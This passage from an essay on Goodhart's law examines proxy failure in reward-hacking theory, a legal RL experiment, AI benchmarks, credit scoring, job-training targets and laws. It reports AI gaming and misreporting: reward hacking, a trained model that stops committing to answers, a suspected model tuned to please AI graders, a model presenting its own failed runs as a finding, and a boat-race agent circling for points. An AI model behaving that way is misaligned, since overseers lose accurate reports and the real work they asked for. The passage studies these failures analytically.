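Karwowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that covers small simulated worlds in which they knew the goal exactly. They describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the combinations of frequencies that the system can achieve form a shape with flat sides, like a cut gem.

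The teacher whose pay depends on marks illustrates this. As before, an hour of explaining adds 2 units of knowledge and 1 mark, an hour of drilling adds 1 unit and 2 marks, and the angle between goal and proxy is about 37 degrees. Now suppose the teacher has only six hours, all equally tiring. The fastest way to raise marks from zero is to add one hour of explaining for every two of drilling. The six hours run out after two of explaining and four of drilling, with 10 marks and 8 units of knowledge. The teacher can then raise marks only by replacing explaining with drilling, and ends with six hours of drilling, 12 marks and 6 units of knowledge.

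Until the path reached the six-hour limit, each step that raised marks also raised knowledge. The path then turned to follow the limit, where raising marks lowers knowledge. Each further limit that a system reaches turns its path again, and the goal may start to fall after any of these turns. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the goal is smaller.

The main measure that Karwowski and colleagues propose is the normalised drop height. It is how far the goal's curve falls from its highest point to its end, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. (Their printed formula makes this number negative, but they report drops as positive.) The teacher could have reached 12 units of knowledge by only explaining, so the peak is 8/12, the end is 6/12 and the drop is 0.17. The measure does not include how far the peak falls short of the best result. A run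 that rose to 8/12 and stayed there would have a drop of zero, even though it fell a third short of the attainable knowledge.

The drop mentioned earlier occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Karwowski and colleagues built the proxies by blending the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, so the figure averages over proxies ranging from nearly perfect to nearly useless.

They also derive a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. In the example, the first stretch gains marks at the steepest rate, which is √5, or 2.24 per unit of distance. The sine of 37 degrees is 0.6, so the threshold is 1.34. Swapping explaining for drilling gains only 0.71 marks per unit, so the rule stops the teacher at the peak of 8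 units of knowledge.

The rule is cautious because it guards against every goal within the permitted angle. Suppose instead that an hour of drilling added 2.2 units of knowledge and an hour of explaining subtracted 0.4. That goal lies at the same 37 degrees from the proxy, on the other side. Knowledge would again be 8 at the stopping point, but carrying on would have raised it to 13.2. In the simulations the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Four-fifths of the experiments had no drop to prevent, so much of that loss was unnecessary. If someone sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Finding a valid limit on the angle beforehand is part of the wider problem of predicting the peak.

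### Can a proxy be safe at any pressure?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for proxies that need no stopping rule. They call a proxy unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises the proxy's expected value never lowers the goal's expected value.

Almost no proxy is unhackable if a system can choose among its actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are proxies that rank every way of behaving exactly as the goal does, and trivial ones that give everything the same score. In the teacher example, the two activities trade off at different rates for marks than for knowledge, so there is always a swap that raises marks and lowers knowledge. A teacher who can divide time as finely as desired can always make a small enough swap.

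Restricting the choices makes a proxy somewhat safer. If the teacher can pick only between two hours of each activity and three hours of each, more marks always means more knowledge. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of permitted behaviours is finite, there are always unhackable pairs of goal and proxy that are neither trivial nor equivalent. The result depends on limiting what a system can do, so it offers little reassurance about a chatbot that can write anything.

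A definition that nearly every useful proxy fails doesn't help a developer decide which ones to worry about. The newer definition from Laidlaw and colleagues is less strict, since it counts only outcomes worse than ordinary behaviour as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as J(π\*) < J(π_ref), where J is the expected true reward, π\* is the behaviour that maximises the proxy, and π_ref is the ordinary behaviour. It then proves a theorem that rules out such an outcome for rewards corrected by its own method.

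Whether a system counts as hacking in Laidlaw's sense depends on where it started. If the teacher ends up producing 6 units of knowledge, that is hacking only if the teacher used to produce more than 6. The teacher's marks are hackable in Skalse's sense either way.

### A legal model that stopped answering

All these measures depend on a sound score for the goal. A small experiment on legal questions shows how quirks in that score and in the experimental set-up can affect the numbers.

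In *Better Call Reward*, Subramanyam Sahoo and Justin Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training favoured those with above-average scores. The score was based on citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3), each measured against the untrained model, and did not include correctness.

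The model became more lawyerly. On 320 test questions, the average answer grew from 107 words to 193, and citations and jargon both increased about elevenfold, from very low levels. Accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Guessing would score 0.500, because the questions had two possible answers.

A model can score that badly only by failing to answer. The share of responses with a readable "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. On the roughly 35 questions it answered, the trained model was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. The missing answers therefore account for the whole fall in its score. It is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning changed, because on a smaller test set it answered only five questions and got one right.

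Sahoo and Shenk's Goodhart Divergence Metric, the moving correlation between proxy and true reward, ended at −0.020. Their Regret Gap, the rise in the proxy that the true reward didn't match, ended at 1.097. Both correctly suggest that the proxy rose without the goal, though neither number means quite what it seems to.

The correlation hovered around zero during training. This is unsurprising, because when a model is guessing, citations and jargon have little to correlate with. A correlation near zero would be alarming if it had once been high, but the metric doesn't show whether a link broke or never existed.

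The Regret Gap depends on how the true reward scores missing answers. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. Before training, 50% of answers were right and 40% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the true reward fell by less than 0.07, so the gap mostly reflects how much the proxy grew. The gap's conversion factor α is also uncertain, because it is estimated from the rise in true reward over the first tenth of training, and there was no clear rise. The gap was also noisy, reaching values near 2, so its final value of 1.097 depends partly on when training ended.

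Even perfect measures would not show why the responses lacked an answer. The model could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of words) per response and was instructed to put its answer on the last line. The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, which would not fit within the limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, and by the end they used all 256. The model may have learned not to commit to an answer, or it may have been about to give one when the limit cut it off.

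Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is the best strategy under such a proxy if committed answers tend to be shorter, but acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. Giving the trained model a higher length limit would be an easy way to separate them. If the answers came back, the remedy would be to keep the higher limit or tell the model to answer first. If they didn't, the reward would have to penalise not answering. The proxy is bad in both cases, but the values −0.020 and 1.097 don't show which repair is needed.

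### Benchmark scores and real work

Outside the laboratory, the most closely watched proxies are benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks on which developers compare models. Developers have strong reasons to do well on them, but the resulting optimisation pressure is hard to measure because nobody outside a company knows how far it has trained a model towards a given test. Researchers therefore compare benchmark scores with measures of real work that are harder to game.

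In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would expect of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard.

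The percentages need careful interpretation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 65% in an earlier round meant that the work satisfied 65% of the grading criteria, possibly the easier ones, and that a human employee would have had to redo it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra made much the same mistake that makes the legal experiment hard to interpret. It set the token limit for an experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

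Two models can tie on an index and still differ at work without any gaming, because an index averages over different strengths. Lee breaks the index down for the two previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 led with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. Someone who used the overall score to choose a model for programming would pick the wrong one, even if none of the benchmarks had been gamed.

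Changes over time are more informative, for the same reason that the Texas researchers compared gains rather than levels. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65%. The next version of Fable gained 17 points, while the next version of Astra gained none. Yet OpenAI reported that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Score inflation would produce this pattern, in which the benchmark score rises but the score on hand-graded work doesn't. But the October round had only 11 tasks, and scores from two rounds are comparable only if the tasks and graders stayed the same. Astra may also have improved at kinds of work that Epoch doesn't do.

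Other comparisons support that last possibility. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2, the reverse of Epoch's order, although Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks Astra first, on 206 tasks from 11 fields such as law, biology and chip design, but rates it poor at software engineering. How far a benchmark diverges from "real work" depends on whose work it is, and Epoch's result is best read as a measure of how well the index fits Epoch's own work.

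The strictest test is whether a client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best system scored 2.5% when the index began. Scores on real projects can therefore be low even while progress is very fast, and a large gap between a benchmark and real work at one moment is poor evidence that the benchmark's gains don't reflect real improvement.

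Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between proxy and goal is growing. A popular benchmark measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Naam compares forecasts based on this measure with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. In that data, the length of task completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. He suggests this is partly because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. A weakness of the comparison is that staff who see a model improve will probably give it messier work, which would hold down its success rate even as it became more capable.

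Hand-grading is slow, so developers increasingly have one AI model judge another's work, which adds another proxy. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is especially good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and notes that most user feedback has been negative. This is an impression, but one can measure the weakness it points to by checking how often a judge passes failed work. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did so for simulated customer-service tasks whose outcomes a program could verify, such as whether a booking had gone through. A judge with generic instructions passed 17.3% of the failures. Instructions refined on cases with known outcomes cut that to 11.5%, but the difference is only three cases and could easily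 be chance. Nobody had trained the customer-service model to please either judge, so both figures describe a proxy before any model is optimised against it. Training a model to win a judge's approval would reward it for finding the failures that the judge lets through.

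## Can a proxy's failure be forecast before anyone targets it?

People who worry about training a model to please a fallible judge predict that the proxy will fail, and how, but not how much training that would take. A ministry choosing a target would like to know in advance whether the proxy will fail, how, and under how much pressure.

### Why a good record is weak evidence

In the 1970s economists fitted equations to past data and used them to simulate new policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, describes such a model as

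yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes whatever the government controls, e is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from the data. To simulate a new policy, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. But θ reflects how people decide what to buy, save and charge. Those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change θ as well.

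One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. Suppose households spend 90% of what they regard as their permanent income, and three quarters of the variation in measured income is permanent. In past data, spending will rise by about 68p for each extra pound of measured income (0.9 × 0.75). A government that used this figure to predict the effect of a one-off tax rebate would greatly overestimate the extra spending, because a rebate hardly changes permanent income. The same figure would underestimate the effect of a permanent tax cut, which would raise spending by 90p per pound.

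Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters kept them accurate through adjustments, such as lowering an equation's intercept after it had predicted too much for several periods. He argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. The Federal Reserve economists Estrella and Fuhrer explain that the argument applies to changes people can observe, and people will usually notice a target with money attached. Forecasting the effects of such a target therefore requires a model of how people choose.

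### Credit scores that borrowers can manipulate

Lenders fit a scoring formula to past borrowers and apply it to new ones, who may know what it rewards. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) assume that the past data are clean and that the lender publishes the formula. New borrowers then choose the manipulation that raises their score most after subtracting its cost.

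Suppose the formula uses one figure, such as income. A borrower with true income x who reports x + a loses (c/2)(a/x)²x by exaggerating, an amount that depends on the size of the exaggeration relative to the truth. If the lender publishes a slope s, each extra unit of reported income adds s to the score. The borrower exaggerates until the loss from another unit would exceed s, so a = (s/c)x and every borrower exaggerates by the same percentage.

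Suppose the slope in the clean data is 1 and c is 2. If the lender publishes a slope of 1, borrowers exaggerate by 50%, and someone with a true income of 10 gets the score of someone with 15. When the lender refits the formula to the new data, the slope falls to 1/1.5, or 0.67. That weakens the incentive, so the next borrowers exaggerate by only 33%, and the next refit raises the slope to 0.75. With further refits, the slope settles near 0.732, where a borrower with a true income of 10 reports 13.66 and gets the correct score of 0.732 × 13.66, or 10.

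Hennessy and Goodhart show that the lender can skip these rounds by solving b = s + s²/c for s, where b is the slope in the clean data. The scores are then as accurate as they would be without manipulation, but the manipulation continues. The borrower in the example spends 1.34 on exaggerating and scores no higher than if everyone reported honestly, but an honest report would now score only 7.32.

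If the cost depends on the absolute size of the exaggeration instead, everyone adds the same amount, and the lender needs to lower only the intercept. By contrast, in the loan-pricing model in Gamba and Hennesy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, safer borrowers already pay low interest rates, so they gain less from exaggerating and do less of it. In the simulations where borrowers choose how much to exaggerate, the refitted slope rises and the intercept falls. In all these models, a useful formula drifts once borrowers respond to it, but the direction depends on who gains from manipulation and what it costs them.

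The size of the drift also depends on those costs. If the lender assumes that c is 2 when it is really 1, borrowers facing a slope of 0.732 exaggerate by 73%, and the one with a true income of 10 scores 12.7. If c varies between borrowers, reported income partly reflects how easily someone can exaggerate, and no single slope can remove that effect. Lenders therefore need evidence on manipulation costs, which past lending data don't contain. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* models the costs of manipulating different behaviours and uses them to design decision rules for a large field experiment in Kenya.

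### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Computer scientists study the yes-or-no version of this problem as strategic classification. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a true score of at least 70, and applicants will inflate their scores by up to 10 points to get a loan. With a pass mark of 70, everyone with a true score of at least 60 gets a loan. With a pass mark of 80, only the applicants the lender wants to approve get one, but those with true scores between 70 and 80 have to inflate them to qualify.

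Performative prediction is the more general case, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes models that are stable from models that are optimal. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) writes this as

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ).

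Here θ is a model, D(θ_PS) is the distribution of cases z once the stable model is in use, and ℓ is the penalty for predicting badly. The stable model has the lowest average penalty on those cases, so retraining it on them leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an app predicts the delay on a road. With no prediction the delay is 60 minutes, and each minute of predicted delay deters enough drivers to cut the actual delay by half a minute, so a prediction of θ minutes produces a delay of 60 − 0.5θ. If the app predicts 60, the delay is 30. If it then predicts 30, the delay is 45. If it keeps predicting the last delay it observed, its next predictions are 45 and 37.5, and they eventually settle at 40, because predicting 40 produces a delay of 40.

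Now suppose each predicted minute cuts the delay by 1.2 minutes. A stable prediction still exists, at about 27.3 minutes, but retraining won't reach it. If the first prediction is 30 minutes, the successive delays are 24, 31.2, 22.6 and 32.9 minutes, and the swings keep growing.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives ε < γ/β as a general condition under which repeated retraining converges. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move when the model changes, γ is how sharply the penalty curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change. If the app's penalty is its squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition requires a response of less than one minute of delay per predicted minute.

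Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model, because the only stable model can be the worst one available, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves. In a hypothetical city that can run up to 10 buses an hour, running θ buses when demand is z gives a net benefit of θz − θ²/2. For any fixed demand, the best choice is θ = z. But demand depends on the service, with z = 0.8θ. Running 10 buses produces a demand of 8 and a net benefit of 30. The planners see a demand of 8 and cut the service to 8 buses, so demand falls to 6.4 and they cut again. Each cut is the best response to the latest data, but the city ends up with no buses and no benefit.

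Of these quantities, ε is the hardest to estimate for a new target. Data collected before the target was set contain no responses to it, so the estimate has to come from a trial, a similar target elsewhere, or a model of how much money or effort manipulation takes.

### What a forecaster has reason to report

A ministry could instead ask outside forecasters whether a planned school target will fail. Someone then has to write a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding which answer was right, and that criterion is a proxy for what the ministry wants to know.

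Suppose a forecasting question resolves "yes" if the correlation between the school test and an audit test falls below 0.5 within two years. Suppose also that the target has a 30% chance of damaging teaching. If it does, the correlation has an 80% chance of falling that far. If it doesn't, the chance is still 20%, perhaps because the pupils tested have become more alike. The chance of a "yes" is therefore 38%, which is what a perfect forecaster will report. A ministry that reads this as the chance of damage will overestimate that chance by 8 points. Even after a "yes", the chance that the target damaged teaching is only 63%.

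Forecasters may also have reasons to misreport. The Brier score penalises them by the squared difference between their stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who cares only about this score does best by stating the probability they believe. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, examine what happens when the report also triggers a decision the forecaster cares about. One of their applications is an AI system whose stated confidence determines whether it may act on its own. A consultancy that advises on a target and hopes to be paid to run it has the same conflict of interest.

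Let p be the consultancy's honest probability that the target will work, and r the probability it reports. The ministry goes ahead with probability q(r). If the consultancy puts a weight of β on accuracy and a value of γ on approval, it chooses r to maximise

−β(r − p)² + γq(r).

Where q is smooth, the best report satisfies r − p = γq′(r)/(2β), where q′(r) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with the report. If γ/β is 0.09 and the chance of approval equals the report, q′ is 1 and the consultancy exaggerates by 0.045. For other scoring rules, when γ is small, the shift is approximately γq′ divided by the curvature of the expected score. A ministry that knows these numbers can subtract the shift from the report.

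But suppose the ministry wants to go ahead only if the target has at least a 40% chance of working. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule is then never a straight line, provided approval isn't worth too much to the forecaster. The ministry should use something like a threshold, and the consultancy will exaggerate to reach it. When γ/β is 0.09, the consultancy will exaggerate by up to √0.09, or 0.3, to guarantee approval. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore let through any target with an honest probability above 0.1, while a threshold of 0.7 lets through exactly those with an honest probability of at least 0.4. But the consultancy then reports 0.7 for every target with an honest probability between 0.4 and 0.7, so the ministry can't use the reports to rank those targets or to decide how closely to watch them.

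The ministry could check past reports against outcomes, but detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² cases. An exaggeration of 0.3 takes about 11 cases and one of 0.045 takes about 500, and few ministries launch 500 targets. The calculation also assumes that every report can be checked. If the ministry drops a target because of a pessimistic forecast, nobody can observe whether the target would have failed.

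### What the designers of job-training targets missed

All these corrections assume that the designer knows how people can influence the measure. Courty and Marschke argue that designers of public targets usually don't, because the people who run a service every day learn more about how to change its figures. Their evidence comes from the US job-training programme whose official measures were a poor guide to how much trainees gained.

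The Department of Labor first tried such measures under an earlier programme, without tying money to them. It found that some centres kept trainees on their books for two or three years after last contact, which left failures out of the results. The department therefore required centres in the new programme to close the file of anyone who had received no training for 90 days. It measured employment on the day the file closed.

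Centres then learned to use the 90 days. They typically closed a file at once if the trainee had a job. Otherwise they waited until the trainee found one or the time ran out. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if centres had been required to report on the last day of training. Centres also chose which financial year to put their failures in. A centre just above its standard would hold unemployed trainees over to the next year, while one far above the standard, or too far below to reach it, would close their files in the current year. The centres that did this most produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings, which suggests that the effort came at the expense of training.

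In 1990 the department moved to measuring employment over the three months after a file closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed centres about their response, and nine of the 11 administrators who answered this part said staff now kept track of trainees until the three months were up. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep trainees on, but none contacted trainees after the third month.

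Courty and Marschke seem to go too far when they conclude that nobody can observe in advance how open a measure is to gaming, so the only way to identify a good measure is to try it. Some critics predicted cream skimming from the start, and later studies found evidence of it. The tricks with dates did surprise the department, but experienced managers might well have predicted those too. They had little reason to volunteer such predictions. A designer could pay a few such managers to look for ways to game a draft measure before it takes effect, which should improve forecasts of how it will fail, though probably not of how often.

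### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about AI designers' lack of foresight. They ask how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain for a highly capable AI to maximise it safely. They measure information in bits, and each answer to "which of these two outcomes is better?" provides at most one bit.

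Their baseline is the best an AI could do on average knowing nothing about either its environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with random settings would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is no higher than this baseline. To stay at or above V, the proxy needs at least

(1/p) × KL(V, v)

bits. Here p is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The quantity v is roughly the true value an AI would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. KL is the divergence used earlier to measure optimisation pressure, here between two yes-or-no events with probabilities V and v.

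If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If no single outcome is attainable more than one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and therefore at least 2.3 million comparisons. If the limit is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion of each.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another.
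- Which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the AI learns about its environment.
- The AI knows the environment and maximises the proxy fully.

Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is too demanding to meet in practice. For a coding agent, one outcome is an entire future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying it might take terabytes, and the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of alternatives. But nobody has measured p or v, and 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes.

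The first assumption is the least realistic. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups that share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because a group of similar outcomes may be as hard to attain as any one of them. That is plausible for narrow groups. But if the designer can convey the value of a group as broad as "the power grid keeps running safely", which a capable AI could nearly always attain, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The third assumption also rules out revising the proxy after seeing how people respond, as the Department of Labor did. Marklund and colleagues suggest the same remedy for AI.

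They also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information can still beat the harmless baseline if the optimisation pressure is low enough. The proof shows that such a pressure exists, but not how to find it. So where the assumptions hold, the theory predicts that a proxy with too few bits will eventually fail, but not how or at what pressure.

### Pilots and small-scale runs

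The obvious way to find a safe level of pressure is to start with a small pilot. It can expose tricks the designers didn't think of, and it provides the data needed to test whether the link between measure and goal weakens once the measure becomes a target. How much one round reveals depends on how people can manipulate the measure. In Gamba and Hennessy's simulations, refitting the formula after one round brings it close to the stable version when borrowers can only add a fixed amount to their figure or leave it alone, but leaves it far from stable when they can choose how much to add and the figure strongly predicts repayment.

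A pilot may also understate gaming, because people respond differently to something temporary. Suppose it costs a training centre $10,000 in staff time to work out how to game a measure, and gaming it then brings in $2,000 a year. The centre would lose money by gaming a two-year pilot but profit from gaming a ten-year scheme. Finding gaming in a pilot is therefore strong evidence of trouble, but finding none is only weak reassurance. The trial of the job-training measures exposed the centres that hid their failures for years. It couldn't expose the use of the 90-day rule, because the department wrote that rule in response to the trial.

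AI developers can raise the pressure in small steps and extrapolate. In the best example so far, Gao and colleagues successfully extrapolated their best-of-n curve from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000. This is a shorter extrapolation than it sounds, because their formula uses the square root of the KL divergence, which is only 30% larger at n = 60,000 than at n = 1,000.

Extrapolating from much smaller runs is riskier. In the earlier invented example, the goal peaks at about n = 150. Suppose a developer knows the initial slope exactly but has measured the goal only at n = 4, where the measured gain is 5% too high. The formula then gives a peak at about n = 1,400.

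Nobody seems to have systematically recorded, in AI or in public policy, how often such forecasts come true. Some safeguards don't require a forecast. Courty and Marschke suggest checking whether trainees have jobs on a random date within a long window. A training centre that doesn't know the date can't time its efforts around it, so its best strategy is to help trainees stay in work throughout.

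## Can the fit between a legal rule and its purpose be counted?

Most laws work through words, unlike the job-training targets, which were numbers. Legislators who want safe roads or quiet parks write rules about speeds and vehicles, because officials can check those. The terms of the rule are the proxy, and its purpose is the goal. Since a rule either covers a case or doesn't, we can measure divergence by counting the cases where its result conflicts with its purpose, without having to measure the goal on a scale.

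### Vehicles in the park

The standard example is an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about it in the Harvard Law Review in 1958. Hart held that a word such as "vehicle" has a core of clear cases, such as cars, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as bicycles. Fuller replied that a rule's wording can never settle a case by itself, and gave the example of a truck displayed in the park as a memorial. If the rule exists to keep visitors safe, its purpose covers an ordinary car but not the memorial. According to *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020), Fuller thought that identifying a rule's purpose always involves a value judgement and isn't a matter of finding out what its makers intended.

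The bicycle and the truck make errors hard to count in different ways. Someone has to decide whether the rule covers bicycles before counting them. The truck is clearly a vehicle, so the rule covers it even though the rule's purpose doesn't.

Schauer called a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, applies both terms to the ban on vehicles in the park. If the ban's only purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive because it keeps out vehicles that emit none. If its purpose is to prevent loud music, it is under-inclusive because people can still carry in speakers.

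### Error rates for a speed limit

Another of Schauer's examples is "Speed Limit 55". Some people drive safely above 55 miles per hour and others drive dangerously below it, but a number is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Police who had to judge each driver's safety would make errors too, so a rule with many errors can still be the best one available.

In statistical terms, over-inclusion produces false positives and under-inclusion produces false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of cases outside the purpose that the rule covers. The false-negative rate is the share of cases within the purpose that the rule misses. Suppose 1,000 drivers pass a camera and 300 drive faster than 55. The table gives invented figures for three purposes the limit might have.

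| What the limit is meant to prevent | Drivers the purpose reaches | Of these, above 55 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous driving | 100 | 60 | 27% (240 of 900) | 40% (40 of 100) |
| Wasted fuel | 350 | 270 | 5% (30 of 650) | 23% (80 of 350) |
| Noise | 200 | 60 | 30% (240 of 800) | 70% (140 of 200) |

The drivers and their speeds are the same in every row. The limit works fairly well for saving fuel. It is useless for reducing noise, because it catches 30% of the loud vehicles and 30% of the quiet ones, which is no better than stopping drivers at random.

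The false-positive rate can make a rule look more accurate than it feels to the people it covers. If the purpose of the limit is to prevent dangerous driving, the safe drivers it catches are false positives. It catches only 27% of safe drivers, but they make up 240 of the 300 drivers it catches, or 80%. The two figures differ so much because dangerous drivers are rare.

Error rates also don't determine where the limit should be. Suppose 100 of the drivers are driving faster than 65, and 35 of those are dangerous. Raising the limit to 65 would spare 175 safe drivers but miss another 25 dangerous ones. The lower limit is better only if missing a dangerous driver is more than seven times as bad as stopping a safe one. These figures also assume that drivers don't respond to the limit, and they would change if some drivers slowed down.

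### Purpose, text and practice

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows a distinction between three kinds of specification from AI safety research. The ideal specification is what a system's designers would ask for if they could express their wishes perfectly, the design specification is what they use to build it, and the revealed specification is what best describes how it behaves. In a 2016 experiment, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI system to win a boat race in a video game, but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to circle the same spot, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats.

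For a law, the three correspond to its purpose, its text, and how courts and officials apply it. The article defines governance misspecification as a failure of the law in practice to achieve its purpose.

A rule can have a different error rate as enforced than as written. If police ignore drivers going slower than 65, the 55 limit has 65 false positives in practice, not 240. Courts can also narrow a law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". A literal reading makes criminals of hundreds of millions of people who share passwords or use social media at work. Courts eventually adopted a narrower reading, but only after prosecutors had charged several people for things like breaking a website's terms of service. A count based on the text would greatly exaggerate the law's over-inclusion, while a count of convictions would leave out people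 who changed their behaviour for fear of prosecution.

### A weapon that was not "in orbit"

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a weapon that the wording didn't cover. Its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System would send a missile into an orbital path and bring it down on a target before it had completed a circuit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* interprets "in orbit" as requiring at least one full circuit of the Earth, and on that reading the weapon was legal. It could also reach the United States without passing the American early-warning radar. The Americans responded by extending their warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

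This resembles adversarial Goodhart, because a party with its own aims took advantage of the gap between the term and its purpose. But nobody was rewarding the Soviet Union for a score, and the term "in orbit" didn't stop working because of a gradual increase in pressure. The resemblance also depends on whether Soviet engineers designed the weapon around the treaty's wording, which would mean the rule changed their behaviour. If they already had the design, the negotiators had simply failed to cover it.

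An error rate would be of little use here, because with one disputed type of weapon, the false-negative rate could only be 0% or 100%. The amount of warning the United States stood to lose mattered more.

### A music player that fell outside the law

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to settle a dispute between record companies and the makers of recording equipment. It allowed Americans to copy music at home, but added a royalty to the price of digital copying equipment. According to a Senate report, it was also meant to prevent people from making digital copies of copies. Congress expected digital audio tape to become the usual format, and wrote detailed rules for devices that could copy a "digital musical recording". The definition of that term excluded recordings stored on anything that also held computer programs, and so excluded recordings on hard drives.

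The law became obsolete in less than six years. Digital tape never became common in American homes, and when the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the law didn't apply because the Rio copied only from a computer's hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the royalty by passing music through a computer.

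The closest match is the regime-change form of extremal Goodhart. The legal term fit home copying well while people used tape, but not after they switched to computers. In extremal Goodhart, though, pressure on the proxy moves the system into the new regime, whereas people presumably bought computers for reasons unrelated to royalties. The court's decision then created an opportunity for adversarial failure, because it showed manufacturers how to avoid being covered by the law.

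In this case, officials could have tracked the share of new digital copying devices on which manufacturers paid the royalty. If that share had fallen, Congress would have had evidence of the problem before the lawsuit.

### From supercomputers to AI models

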